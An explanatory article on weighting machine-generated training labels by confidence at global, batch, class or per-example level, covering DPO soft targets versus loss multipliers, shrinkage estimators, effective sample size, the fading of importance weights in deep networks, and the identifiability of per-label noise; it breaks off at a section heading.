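# Global, per-batch and per-example confidence weighting when training on machine-generated labels

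## What does it mean to weight a machine-generated label by confidence?

A machine-learning model learns from labeled examples. A label might be the name of the animal in a picture, the answer to a question, or the better of two replies. Paying people to label data is expensive, so another model often does it, or the model in training labels its own data. A machine-generated label is a training target produced by a model, and that model is called the labeler. Some of its labels are wrong. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a given label is correct, and a training method can use it to reduce the effect of wrong labels.

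Methods differ in how many labels share this estimate. Global weighting uses one value for a whole labeler, dataset or round of training. Batch-level weighting computes a value from the examples in the current training batch, or from a running average over batches. Per-example weighting gives every label its own value. How a method uses the value in training is a separate choice, and it affects what each kind of weighting can achieve.

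### Where the labels come from

A pseudo-label is a classifier's own guess about an unlabelled example. A photo classifier might assign 97% probability to "cat" for a new picture and then be trained on "cat" as if a person had supplied the label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) takes the guess from a lightly altered copy of the picture and, if the classifier is confident enough, uses it as the target for a heavily distorted copy.

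Language models more often learn from preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies that label, for instance by comparing two summaries of the same news story. A self-rewarding model both writes and judges the responses. For example, it might write several answers to a question about poaching eggs, score them, and train to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. A weak teacher is a less capable model whose labels train a more capable one. For example, a large model might learn from a small model's choice of the politer of two replies to a customer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) used a labeler with 125 million parameters to train a model with 1.3 billion.

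The errors have several origins. A classifier may label a blurred fox as a dog, and a small teacher model may not have learned enough medicine to distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one. Preference labelling forces a choice even between two equally good answers, which makes the choice close to arbitrary. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem at the centre of its account of self-rewarding. Errors can also build up when a model labels its own training data, because the next round's labeler has trained on them.

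### The two losses

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower a loss, a number for how badly the output fits the label. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of each step, and the learning rate scales it. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy:

loss = −log q(label)

Here q(label) is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is zero when q(label) is 1 and grows without limit as q(label) approaches 0.

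For preference pairs, most of the methods discussed here build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Call the response with the "better" label A and the other one B. Then

m = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

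loss = −log p

π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to response A, and π₀(A) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B, and p converts the margin into a preference probability. When the model starts out identical to its reference copy, m is 0 and p is 0.5 for every pair.

The positive constant β comes from the objective behind DPO, where it multiplies a penalty for drifting from the reference copy. In the loss, a larger β means a smaller drift is enough to reach a given p. Reaching p = 0.75 takes a margin of 1.10, so the term in square brackets must reach 11.0 when β is 0.1, but only 2.2 when β is 0.5.

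### Multiply, soften or drop

A confidence number can enter these losses in three ways.

The weight w can multiply the loss −log p, so that a doubtful label causes a smaller training step. Statisticians call the general technique importance weighting, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) lists label-noise correction among its uses. Afzali and colleagues set w = 2C − 1, where C is the weak teacher's probability for its own choice, so a choice with probability 0.5 has weight 0 and a certain one has weight 1.

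It can soften the target. The label "A is better" becomes "A is better with probability C", and the loss becomes

−C log p − (1 − C) log(1 − p)

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies this to preference pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) writes it with a single flip rate ε, so C = 1 − ε for every pair. A variant for classification mixes the label with the model's current prediction, so a confident prediction can partly override a label it contradicts.

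A method can also drop every label whose confidence falls below a threshold. This amounts to using a multiplier of 0 or 1, except that the loss is averaged differently. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) averages the reweighted loss over the whole batch, so low weights shrink the gradient step. It averages the selection loss over only the kept examples, so the step keeps its usual scale and each kept example counts for more.

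### Where training stops

The gradient separates these options more clearly than the losses do. For plain DPO the push on a pair, meaning the factor in front of "make A likelier and B less likely", is proportional to

1 − p

DPO already weights examples unequally, by a factor that is larger when the model disagrees more with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the language model could degenerate. But the factor doesn't depend on whether the model or the label is right. If the model orders a pair correctly and the label is wrong, the model assigns a low probability p to the labeled order, and training pushes it strongly in the wrong direction.

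With a soft target, the first term of the loss contributes C(1 − p) to the push and the second subtracts (1 − C)p. The sum is

C − p

The push reaches zero when the model's preference probability equals C. Past that point, it reverses and moves the probability back toward C. Cross-entropy behaves the same way because the push on each class's raw score is the target share minus the predicted share.

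With a multiplier, the push is

w(1 − p)

This gradient is smaller than DPO's by a constant factor, and it vanishes only as p approaches 1. A pair with w = 0.2 therefore still pushes p toward 1, but with a fifth of the gradient that a pair with w = 1 would have at the same p. Limited training time or conflict with other pairs may keep p from getting there, but the pair's own loss keeps decreasing as p approaches 1.

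The multiplier 2C − 1 and a soft target differ most for a label with C = 0.5. The multiplier gives the pair no weight, while the soft target trains the model towards indifference between the two responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this indifference as a defect, since a model that has to write good text needs the best response and has little use for matching how opinion divides. It instead multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2C − 1, which shrinks the gradient to zero for evenly split pairs. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and a known reward, soft targets reproduced the training data, including a peak at low-reward actions, while the scaled version moved probability towards high-reward ones. Plain DPO did so too, without using confidence, so the toy problem is evidence of a drawback of soft targets more than of a benefit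 from the multiplier.

There is, however, a statistical case for softening labels. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) treats each label as one random draw from people's preferences. An unsoftened label then gives a gradient that is right on average but noisy, while a target of 0.5 removes both the noise and all the information. The best target lies between the two, and is closer to 0.5 when people are more evenly divided.

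With global weighting, it matters a great deal whether confidence is used as a multiplier on the loss or as a soft target. If every label in the set has the same weight w, then w factors out of the average loss, and training with w = 0.5 is ordinary training with half the learning rate. Under Adam, an optimizer common in language-model training, even that effect mostly disappears, because Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. A global multiplier matters only when the loss has another part to balance against, such as a set of human labels, or when the multiplier changes from round to round. A global soft target always affects training, because it moves the stopping point of every pair and changes the pairs' relative weight. For example, with one pair at p = 0.3 and another at p = 0.7, plain DPO pushes the first 2.3 times as hard as the second, while a shared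 target of 0.8 raises that ratio to 5.

### The levels

A method can also use one number per group of labels, rather than one for all labels or one for each label. *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a method that groups labels by class. It adjusts the threshold for each class according to how well the classifier is learning that class, whereas FixMatch uses a constant high threshold.

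| Level | What shares a number | Example | How the number acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler or round | All pairs in one round of self-rewarding | Wang and colleagues: agreement between the current model's rankings and the previous model's, averaged over all prompts | Soft target |
| Batch | Pairs with similar model forecasts, pooled over the batches so far | Huang and colleagues: running rate at which forecasts and labels disagree | Soft target |
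| Class | All examples with the same predicted class | *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning*: a moving threshold | Drop |
| Example | Nothing | Afzali and colleagues: the weak teacher's probability for each choice | Multiplier |

The batch row is a hybrid because its method sorts pairs into bins by the model's forecast before averaging. The last column matters when comparing levels. If a per-example multiplier beats a global soft target, the result alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the change in level or from using a multiplier instead of a soft target.

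### Kinds of error, kinds of doubt

Which level fits depends partly on how the errors arise. Song and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Chowdhury and colleagues use this model for preference pairs, where each label flips with probability ε. Under class-conditional noise, errors depend only on the true class, so a dog is mislabeled "cat" more often than "fish". Under instance-dependent noise, they also depend on the example, so a dog in fog is mislabeled more often than a dog in sunlight.

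A per-example number can carry information even under uniform noise, provided that something other than the label indicates the true class. Uniform noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong before anyone compares it with its example. After the comparison, some labels are more doubtful than others. For example, "fish" on an obvious photograph of a dog is almost certainly a mistake. Matching a global number to uniform noise, a class number to class-conditional noise and a per-example number to the remaining patterns is therefore only a reasonable first guess.

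A low confidence can also mean two different things. The labeler may be unreliable, or the example may have no clear answer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* combines the two in one formula. If a share v of people prefer A, and labels flip at a rate ε, then

C = (1 − ε)v + ε(1 − v)

C can be 0.7 for two different reasons. If 70% of readers prefer summary A and the labels never flip, a model that ends at p = 0.7 has matched its readers. If every reader prefers A but 30% of labels flip, p should be 1, and a model that ends at 0.7 has learned the labeler's error rate along with the preference. Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss corrects for this bias when the flip rate is known. A better labeler would help only in the second case, because the labels in the first have no errors.

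The scales in use do not always separate these meanings. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), a weight of 1 keeps the label, 0 reverses it, and 0.5 makes it uninformative, either because the pair is a tie or because the label is no better than chance. On Afzali and colleagues' scale, an uninformative label has a weight of 0, and a label with a weight of 0.5 counts at half strength.

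### Five pairs, worked through

A labeler might assign confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 to five preference pairs. The global target for all five is the mean, 0.75, while the per-example target for each pair is its own confidence. The last two columns of the table show the push later in training, when the model has reached p = 0.7 on every pair.

| Confidence and per-example target | Global target | Margin at which the per-example target stops training | Multiplier 2C − 1 | Push at p = 0.7, per-example target | Push at p = 0.7, multiplier |
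|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.7 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.94 | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.27 |

At the first step, with p at 0.5, per-example soft targets and multipliers both give pushes of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The global target gives each pair 0.25, for the same total of 1.25. By p = 0.7, the per-example targets are pulling the model back on the two lowest-confidence pairs, while the multipliers are still pushing it forward on all five and the global target is pushing by only 0.05 on each. A threshold of 0.8 would keep only the last two pairs, or none if it were applied to the mean of 0.75.

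Whether the finer targets are an improvement depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If labels with a confidence of 0.55 are right 55% of the time, and likewise for the other four, the per-example targets are exact and the global target is off by 0.20, 0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.20. If all five labels are right 75% of the time and the differences in confidence are due to chance, the global target is exact and the per-example targets are off by those same amounts.

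## Why can one average confidence beat a separate estimate for every label?

Real labels usually fall between these two cases. Some are more reliable than others, but there is little evidence about any single label. A separate confidence for each label reflects both real differences in reliability and random noise from the small sample, while an average leaves out both.

### Bias and variance

Let c be the true probability that a particular label is correct, and C the confidence that a method assigns to it. The expected squared error of C has two parts:

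expected (C − c)² = (expected C − c)² + variance of C

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is the average error over repeated estimates of C. The second is the variance, which measures how much C varies from one estimate to the next. Squared error is a reasonable measure because ending at p = C instead of p = c raises a model's expected loss by roughly (C − c)² divided by 2c(1 − c).

A global value pools evidence from every label, so its variance is tiny. But it is biased for almost every individual label, and its squared bias, averaged over the labels, equals the variance of c between labels. A per-example value has low bias but high variance. Suppose a method collects k independent votes on whether a label is correct, each a "yes" with probability c, and uses the share of yes votes as C. This share has no bias, but its variance is c(1 − c)/k.

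Suppose c averages 0.7 across the labels, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The global value of 0.7 has an error of 0.1², or 0.01. For the per-example value, c(1 − c) averages 0.20 (0.7 × 0.3 minus the variance of 0.01), so the error with k votes is 0.20/k. Five votes give an error of 0.04, four times the global error. The two errors are equal at 20 votes, and at 40 votes the per-example error is 0.005, half the global error.

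A label with c = 0.7 gets five yes votes out of five 17% of the time, and the per-example method then treats it as certain. Across all the labels, the vote shares have a standard deviation of 0.22, more than twice the true standard deviation of 0.1, so a plot of them would show large differences in reliability that are mostly noise. The global value also has to be estimated, but with five votes on each of 1,000 labels, the estimate has a squared error of about 0.00005. Even estimating it from 100 labels, each checked once by a person, would add a squared error of only 0.002.

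The number of votes per label at which the two methods tie depends heavily on the spread in reliability. If the standard deviation of c is 0.2, the per-example estimate needs only five votes to be more accurate than the average. If it is 0.05, the two tie at 83 votes. Correlation between votes also limits the per-example estimate. If the votes on a label have a correlation of 0.05, the per-example error never falls below 0.01, however many votes the method collects, and repeated votes from one model could easily be that correlated. CREAM's use of a single score per round is based on this kind of variance argument, and so, in part, is β-DPO, a variant of DPO that sets β for each batch.

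The comparison understates how well per-example values work in one respect. The push from a soft target is C − p, so errors in C that average to zero will largely cancel over a group of similar examples, provided the model treats those examples alike. Ten similar pairs with the same c and five votes each provide as much evidence as one pair with 50 votes, and their average confidence has an error of only 0.004. Errors from the global value don't cancel in this way. If every label on a foggy photograph has c = 0.55, all of them get 0.7, and the model learns the same error from each one.

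This cancellation fails when a network memorizes individual targets. It also fails with thresholds, because a threshold favors labels whose confidence estimates are too high by chance. If every label has c = 0.7 and a method keeps those with at least four yes votes out of five, it keeps 53% of them. Their average estimated confidence is 0.86, but their accuracy is still 70%, so the method discards nearly half the data without improving accuracy.

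### Shrinkage

A method can also mix the two estimates:

C = B × (share of yes votes) + (1 − B) × (overall average)

If s is the variance of c between labels and v is the sampling variance of the vote share, the error of the mixture is B²v + (1 − B)²s. The error is lowest, at sv/(s + v), when B = s/(s + v). With five votes, s is 0.01 and v is 0.04, so the best B is 0.2 and the error is 0.008. Five yes votes out of five then give a confidence of 0.76 instead of 1.

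| Votes per label | Global error | Per-example error | Weight B on the individual estimate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.0095 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 40 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.0033 |

Shrinkage has the lowest error in every row, but at five votes most of the improvement comes from giving the individual estimates little weight. Moving from separate values to the global one cuts the error from 0.040 to 0.010, and shrinkage cuts it by only another 0.002. Shrinkage requires a value for s, which can be estimated as the observed variance of the vote shares minus the variance that sampling alone would produce. In this example, that is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01.

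The idea goes back to an estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Efron and Morris explained in a 1975 article that, at least for normally distributed data, shrinking three or more separate averages towards a common guess lowers their total expected squared error whatever the true values are. With ten averages of unit variance, the total falls from 10 to 2 if the guess is exactly right, and it still falls slightly if the guess is poor. They applied the method to baseball averages, toxoplasmosis rates and a problem in statistical testing, and in each case got less than half the squared error of the plain averages. The guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. In the five-vote example, a label with c = 0.95 ends up at 0.75 on average and loses most of its advantage.

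A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. A language model writes several answers to each mathematics question, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training compares each mark with a baseline, an estimate of how often the model gets that question right. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for mixing a question's own average with the batch average, and proves that neither average alone is best as long as questions differ in difficulty and answers vary. In experiments with 64 questions per batch and four answers per question, the mixture outperformed the per-question baseline across several models and benchmarks. However, errors in a baseline do less harm than errors in a confidence. The method leaves each answer out of its own baseline, so an error there only makes the gradient noisier, whereas an error in a soft target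 moves the point where training stops.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Statisticians faced this trade-off long ago when weighting forecasts. If forecasts are unbiased and uncorrelated and their variances are known, the best weights are inversely proportional to those variances. Two forecasts with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their weighted average has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a simple average.

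In practice someone has to estimate the variances from past errors, and in applications the simple average often wins. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explained it by the habit of deriving optimal weights as if they were fixed numbers and then plugging in noisy estimates. If the estimated weight w is independent of the two forecasts, the noise adds

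variance of w × variance of the difference between the forecasts

Suppose both forecasts have a variance of 1. Equal weights give a combined variance of 0.50, while estimated weights that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1 give 0.52. If the variances are instead 1 and 4, the same noise raises the combined variance from its minimum of 0.80 to 0.85, but equal weights give 1.25. Estimating weights therefore helps when the forecasts differ enough in quality.

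Claeskens and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation that estimated weights for two forecasts from 30 observations, repeated a million times. When the forecasts were about equally good, the estimated optimal weights gave a variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When the forecasts differed, estimated weights were up to about 15% better. A simpler formula that ignored the correlation between the forecasts required fewer estimates, and its worst loss was only about 1%.

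They also found that when the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the errors in the two can be correlated, which biases the combination even when each forecast is unbiased. The risk is similar when a model supplies both a label and its confidence in that label.

Other work on the puzzle also points to estimation error. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a result that the gains from optimal weights are often too small to make up for this error, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes estimated weights that are further from the true optimum than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that the standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot distinguish combinations that use the same forecasts with different weights. Benchmark comparisons of weighting schemes could have the same weakness. If so, a tie between global and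 per-example weighting would be poor evidence that they are equally good.

Per-example weights are harder to estimate than forecast weights. People who combine forecasts usually learn a few weights from a long record, while per-example weighting needs one for every label and may have very little evidence about each. But a labeler's accuracy may also differ much more between easy and hard examples than accuracy differs between two competent forecasters, in which case the potential gain from weighting is larger.

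### What unequal weights cost

Even a perfectly known set of weights has a price, because unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 500 labels have weight 1 and 500 doubtful ones have weight 0.1, the weights sum to 550 and their squares sum to 505. The set therefore has an effective size of 550²/505, or about 599 equally weighted labels. Dropping the doubtful labels would leave 500. In the earlier worked example, the multiplier 2C − 1 gives the five pairs an effective size of 3.8.

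Kish's formula assumes that every observation is equally noisy, so it measures the precision that weighting loses but not the precision it gains when some observations are noisier than others. Suppose the 1,000 observations are measurements of one quantity, and the down-weighted half really has ten times the variance of the rest. Inverse-variance weighting, which is optimal here, gives weights of 1 and 0.1 and makes the set as precise as 550 of the better measurements. Equal weights would make it only as precise as 182. So weights of 1 and 0.1 triple the precision if the difference in quality is real, but reduce it by 40% if all the measurements are equally noisy.

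Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that a similar quantity limits what a learning algorithm can promise. Importance weights correct for training data from the wrong population: each example gets the ratio of its probability in the target population to its probability in the training data, and these ratios average 1. With n training examples and bounded weights, the gap between the weighted training error and the true error has a leading term proportional to

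√(average squared weight / n)

Since the weights average 1, n divided by the average squared weight is Kish's effective sample size. The result assumes the weights are known exactly, so the loss of effective sample size is in addition to any estimation error.

In one simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the training data had less than a third of the target population's spread, and a few extreme points received enormous weights. The classifier's error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples. Learning succeeded when the training data had three-quarters of the target's spread. Cortes and colleagues then sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave every example its group's average weight. This method can range from ordinary per-example weighting, with one example per group, to equal weighting, with all examples in a single group. They chose the grouping by cross-validation,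 and the error fell faster than with the exact individual weights. Capping the largest weights, a common remedy, made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse.

A gentler version raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino describe this as accepting some bias in return for stability. With a power of one half, the weights of 1 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.32, and the effective size rises from 599 to 787. A power of zero makes all the weights equal.

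### The tilt towards easy examples

Multiplying the loss by confidence also changes which population the model learns from, giving more influence to examples the labeler finds easy. This is a side effect of confidence weighting, whereas importance weighting changes the population on purpose. If 500 clear photographs have weight 1 and 500 foggy ones have weight 0.1, the foggy ones fall from half of the training weight to 9%, even though users may still submit foggy photographs half the time. When the training examples already match those the model will be used on, the correct importance weight is 1 for every example, and any departure from it introduces a possible bias into the bounds of Cortes and colleagues.

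Global weighting doesn't favor confidently labeled examples over doubtful ones within a dataset. Soft targets do early in training, when a target near 0.5 barely changes the model, but they still train the model to predict the right probability on the doubtful examples.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, argue for weighting in the opposite direction. They recommend more weight for examples close to the boundary between classes, because these determine where the boundary ends up and emphasizing them speeds up training. Their analysis takes the labels as given. With machine-generated labels, an example may look hard because its label is wrong, and extra weight would then do more damage. A method that uses only the labeler's confidence cannot easily distinguish these mislabeled examples from hard examples with correct labels, which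 are especially useful.

### Weights that fade

It is doubtful that weighting training examples has the intended effect in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog" early in training, but there was no clear relation after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Seventeen models trained with different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, on average, while networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

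The result held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, which is much closer to training on machine-generated labels. It also held for BERT, a language model they trained to recognize paraphrases, but the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle there, compared with the three or four typical for that model.

The cause lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making its scores more extreme. For an example with a large margin u, meaning that the correct class is far ahead, the loss is about e^(−u). A weight w turns this into

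w × e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log w))

A tenfold weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 3 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. In a linear classifier, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, regardless of the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 3 is the same as including an example three times, and the copies don't move the boundary because they sit in the same place as the original.

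Xu and colleagues proved that the weights change the speed of training but not this end point, as long as the model can fit every label and each weight stays above some positive minimum. When a linear model cannot fit all the labels, the weights do affect the final solution. This agrees with a summary in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones. The positive minimum matters because a weight of zero removes an example, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class had a lasting effect on the networks' answers while down-weighting it did not.

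Later work has looked for ways to keep the effect:

- **Regularization.** An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the scores from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They were uneasy about the remedy, because the strength of a weight then depends on an unrelated setting. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger effect need not mean better results on new data.
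- **Early stopping.** Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples for each of two classes and 10 for each of two others. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions by step 70. Without them, it began to separate the two rare classes from each other only around step 183. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions end in the same place. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weights matter early in training.
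- **Other losses.** Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that shrinks like 1/u. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, so its influence lasts. On two image datasets, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy, with networks that fitted all the training data.

These experiments mostly weighted whole classes to correct an imbalance, and none used preference pairs. But DPO's −log p loss has the same exponential tail, so the argument should also apply to a model that trains long enough to fit every pair. Preference training often makes only a few passes over the data, and multipliers probably still have much of their effect at that stage.

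### Multipliers and soft targets

The effect of a soft target does not fade in this way. The proof by Xu and colleagues applies only to losses that approach zero as the margin grows, whereas the loss for a soft target is lowest at p = C. A network that can fit every target therefore keeps the differences between them.

Errors in those targets also persist. With five votes per label, such a network would eventually reproduce the full squared error of 0.04, and it would be completely certain about every label that happened to get five yes votes. Multipliers computed from the same votes would distort early training and then lose their influence, though by then the network would also have fitted the wrong labels. The case for an average, or for heavy shrinkage, is therefore strongest for soft targets in long training runs. For multipliers, the choice of level matters most in short runs. With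 thresholds, noisy estimates are a risk in runs of any length, because any example they remove stays out of training.

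## Can the reliability of a single label be known at all?

The vote-counting examples assumed that a method can check, with some error, whether a label is correct. Usually it has only the labels themselves. Collecting more labels reduces sampling error, but even knowing exactly how often the labeler gives each answer may not determine how reliable a single label is. Statisticians would say that this reliability is often not identifiable, because different values of it can produce the same data.

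### Two explanations of the same labels

A confidence of 0.7 in a preference label could reflect either divided readers or labeling errors, and class labels have the same ambiguity. If a labeler answers "fox" 70% of the time for a certain photograph and "dog" 30% of the time, two situations fit:

- Clear photograph, 30% labeling error: 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7
- Ambiguous photograph, no labeling error: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

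Each line multiplies the chance that the animal is a fox by the chance that a fox is labeled "fox", then adds the chance that it is a dog times the chance that a dog is labeled "fox". In the ambiguous case, 70% of the animals that look like this are foxes, and the labeler is always right, perhaps because it has a second photograph. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) add an intermediate possibility in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. If 70% of the animals are foxes, but the labeler gets 10% of foxes and 23.3% of dogs wrong, the label "fox" still appears 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases.

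### Why three labels are enough

Liu and colleagues proved that an example's own error rates are identifiable with three labels, but not with two. The labels must have the same error rates and be independent given the true class, meaning that once the true class is known, one label gives no information about another. They must also be informative, which with two classes means that the label "fox" is more likely for one class than for the other.

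Three is the right number of labels because, with two classes, there are three unknowns: the chance of a fox, the error rate on foxes and the error rate on dogs. One label gives one frequency, two interchangeable labels give two, and three give three. The columns below show two situations that pairs of labels cannot distinguish.

| | 50% foxes | 80% foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes labeled "fox" | 90% | 80% |
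| Dogs labeled "fox" | 50% | 30% |
| One label: "fox" | 70% | 70% |
| Two labels: both "fox" | 53% | 53% |
| Three labels: all "fox" | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Chance that a "fox" label is right | 64% | 91% |

For any number of classes K, the proof uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. Each label has an error table, with one row per true class listing the probability of every possible answer. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number r for which every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With p labels, the tables are identifiable if

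sum of the Kruskal ranks ≥ 2K + p − 1

With K classes, an informative label has rank K. The ranks of three such labels add up to 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 whenever there are at least two classes. The ranks of two labels add up to 2K, one short of the required 2K + 1. Falling short does not by itself rule out identifiability, so Liu and colleagues separately constructed different tables that produce the same pairs of labels. Even with three labels, a labeler that is wrong 80% of the time looks the same as one that is right 80% of the time with the class names swapped. Assuming that labels are right more often than wrong removes this ambiguity.

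Reliability can be identifiable and still be hard to estimate. The theorem assumes we know exactly how often each combination of three labels occurs for that example, which a single set of three labels cannot provide. Reliably telling the two columns of the table apart would take several hundred sets.

Class-conditional noise can be estimated from much less information, because all examples of a class share the same error rates, and one label per example can be enough. Estimation usually requires anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. If 1,000 photographs certainly show dogs and 80 of them are labeled "cat", the dog-to-cat error rate is about 8% for all dogs. Under instance-dependent noise, the same photographs may provide no information about the error rate for a dog in fog. A class-level error rate can therefore often be identified when a per-example rate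 cannot, though it may be biased. Liu and colleagues proved that using one error table for two groups with different tables causes an error that grows with the difference between them.

### Asking the same model again

A language model can easily label an example many times, but its answers are not independent given the true label. If the model mistakes a certain fox for a dog, most of its answers will be "dog". Even someone who knows the animal is a fox should therefore think a second "dog" more likely after seeing the first. Ten answers measure how consistent the model is, which can be very different from how often it is right.

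Samples drawn separately are independent if the photograph is held fixed too, but then they are uninformative. They depend only on the photograph and the model, so the chance of "fox" is the same whichever animal was really there. This applies to any labeler that sees only the photograph, so the three-label theorem is more useful for groups of similar examples than for a single one.

### Ways round the problem

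One solution is to get the missing information from outside. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, assume that every label comes with the probability that it is correct. For a photograph with the label "dog", they calculate

chance that a dog here gets the label "dog" = confidence × P(label "dog") / P(dog)

Both probabilities are for that photograph. A classifier trained on the raw labels estimates the numerator, and the classifier in training estimates the denominator. With a confidence of 0.9 and estimates of 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.77. Because the confidence covers only the class the labeler chose, the method uses averages for the other classes. It also needs anchor points, and it assumes that fog can make a mistake more likely but cannot change which wrong class a mislabeled dog gets. Training then passes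 the classifier's prediction through the example's error table before comparing it with the label, a technique called forward correction.

Berthon and colleagues suggest taking the confidence from a neural network's output probabilities, which the network already produces. But this assumes that the labeler is calibrated, which we cannot confirm from the labels alone.

Similar examples can also supply the missing labels. If a photograph and its two nearest neighbors show the same kind of animal and share an error table, their three labels can serve as three labels for one photograph. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that over 99% of examples share a true class with both neighbors when similarity is measured by a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% do with weaker networks. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu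 and colleagues, 2022) uses a softer assumption, training a network to predict each example's error table and penalizing differences between the tables of nearby examples.

Cheng and colleagues justify this with evidence that people tend to give similar-looking images the same wrong label. That supports shared error rates, but it weakens the case for treating neighbors' labels as independent, since those labels would tend to be wrong together. For example, a model that mislabels one photo of a fox in fog will probably mislabel the next one too.

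Features of the example, such as ear shape or fur color, can also replace extra labels. For a group of examples that share an error table, Liu and colleagues need at least as many features as classes, and the features must be informative and independent given the true class. If the groups are unknown, the method needs far more features, such as 99 for ten classes and five groups.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, assume instead that the true class causes the example. A house number exists before anyone photographs it, so photographs of the same digit should form a cluster that a model can find without labels. The noisy labels then mainly serve to name the clusters. Yao and colleagues claim only that this encourages identifiability. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves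 identifiability, but only if the method recovers the part of the input that causes the errors. The causal assumption fits preference pairs poorly, because both responses exist before anyone judges which is better.

If people have labeled some of the examples, a method can compare the model's labels with theirs. *Instant* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this to set a threshold for each example.

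### Dawid-Skene and GLAD

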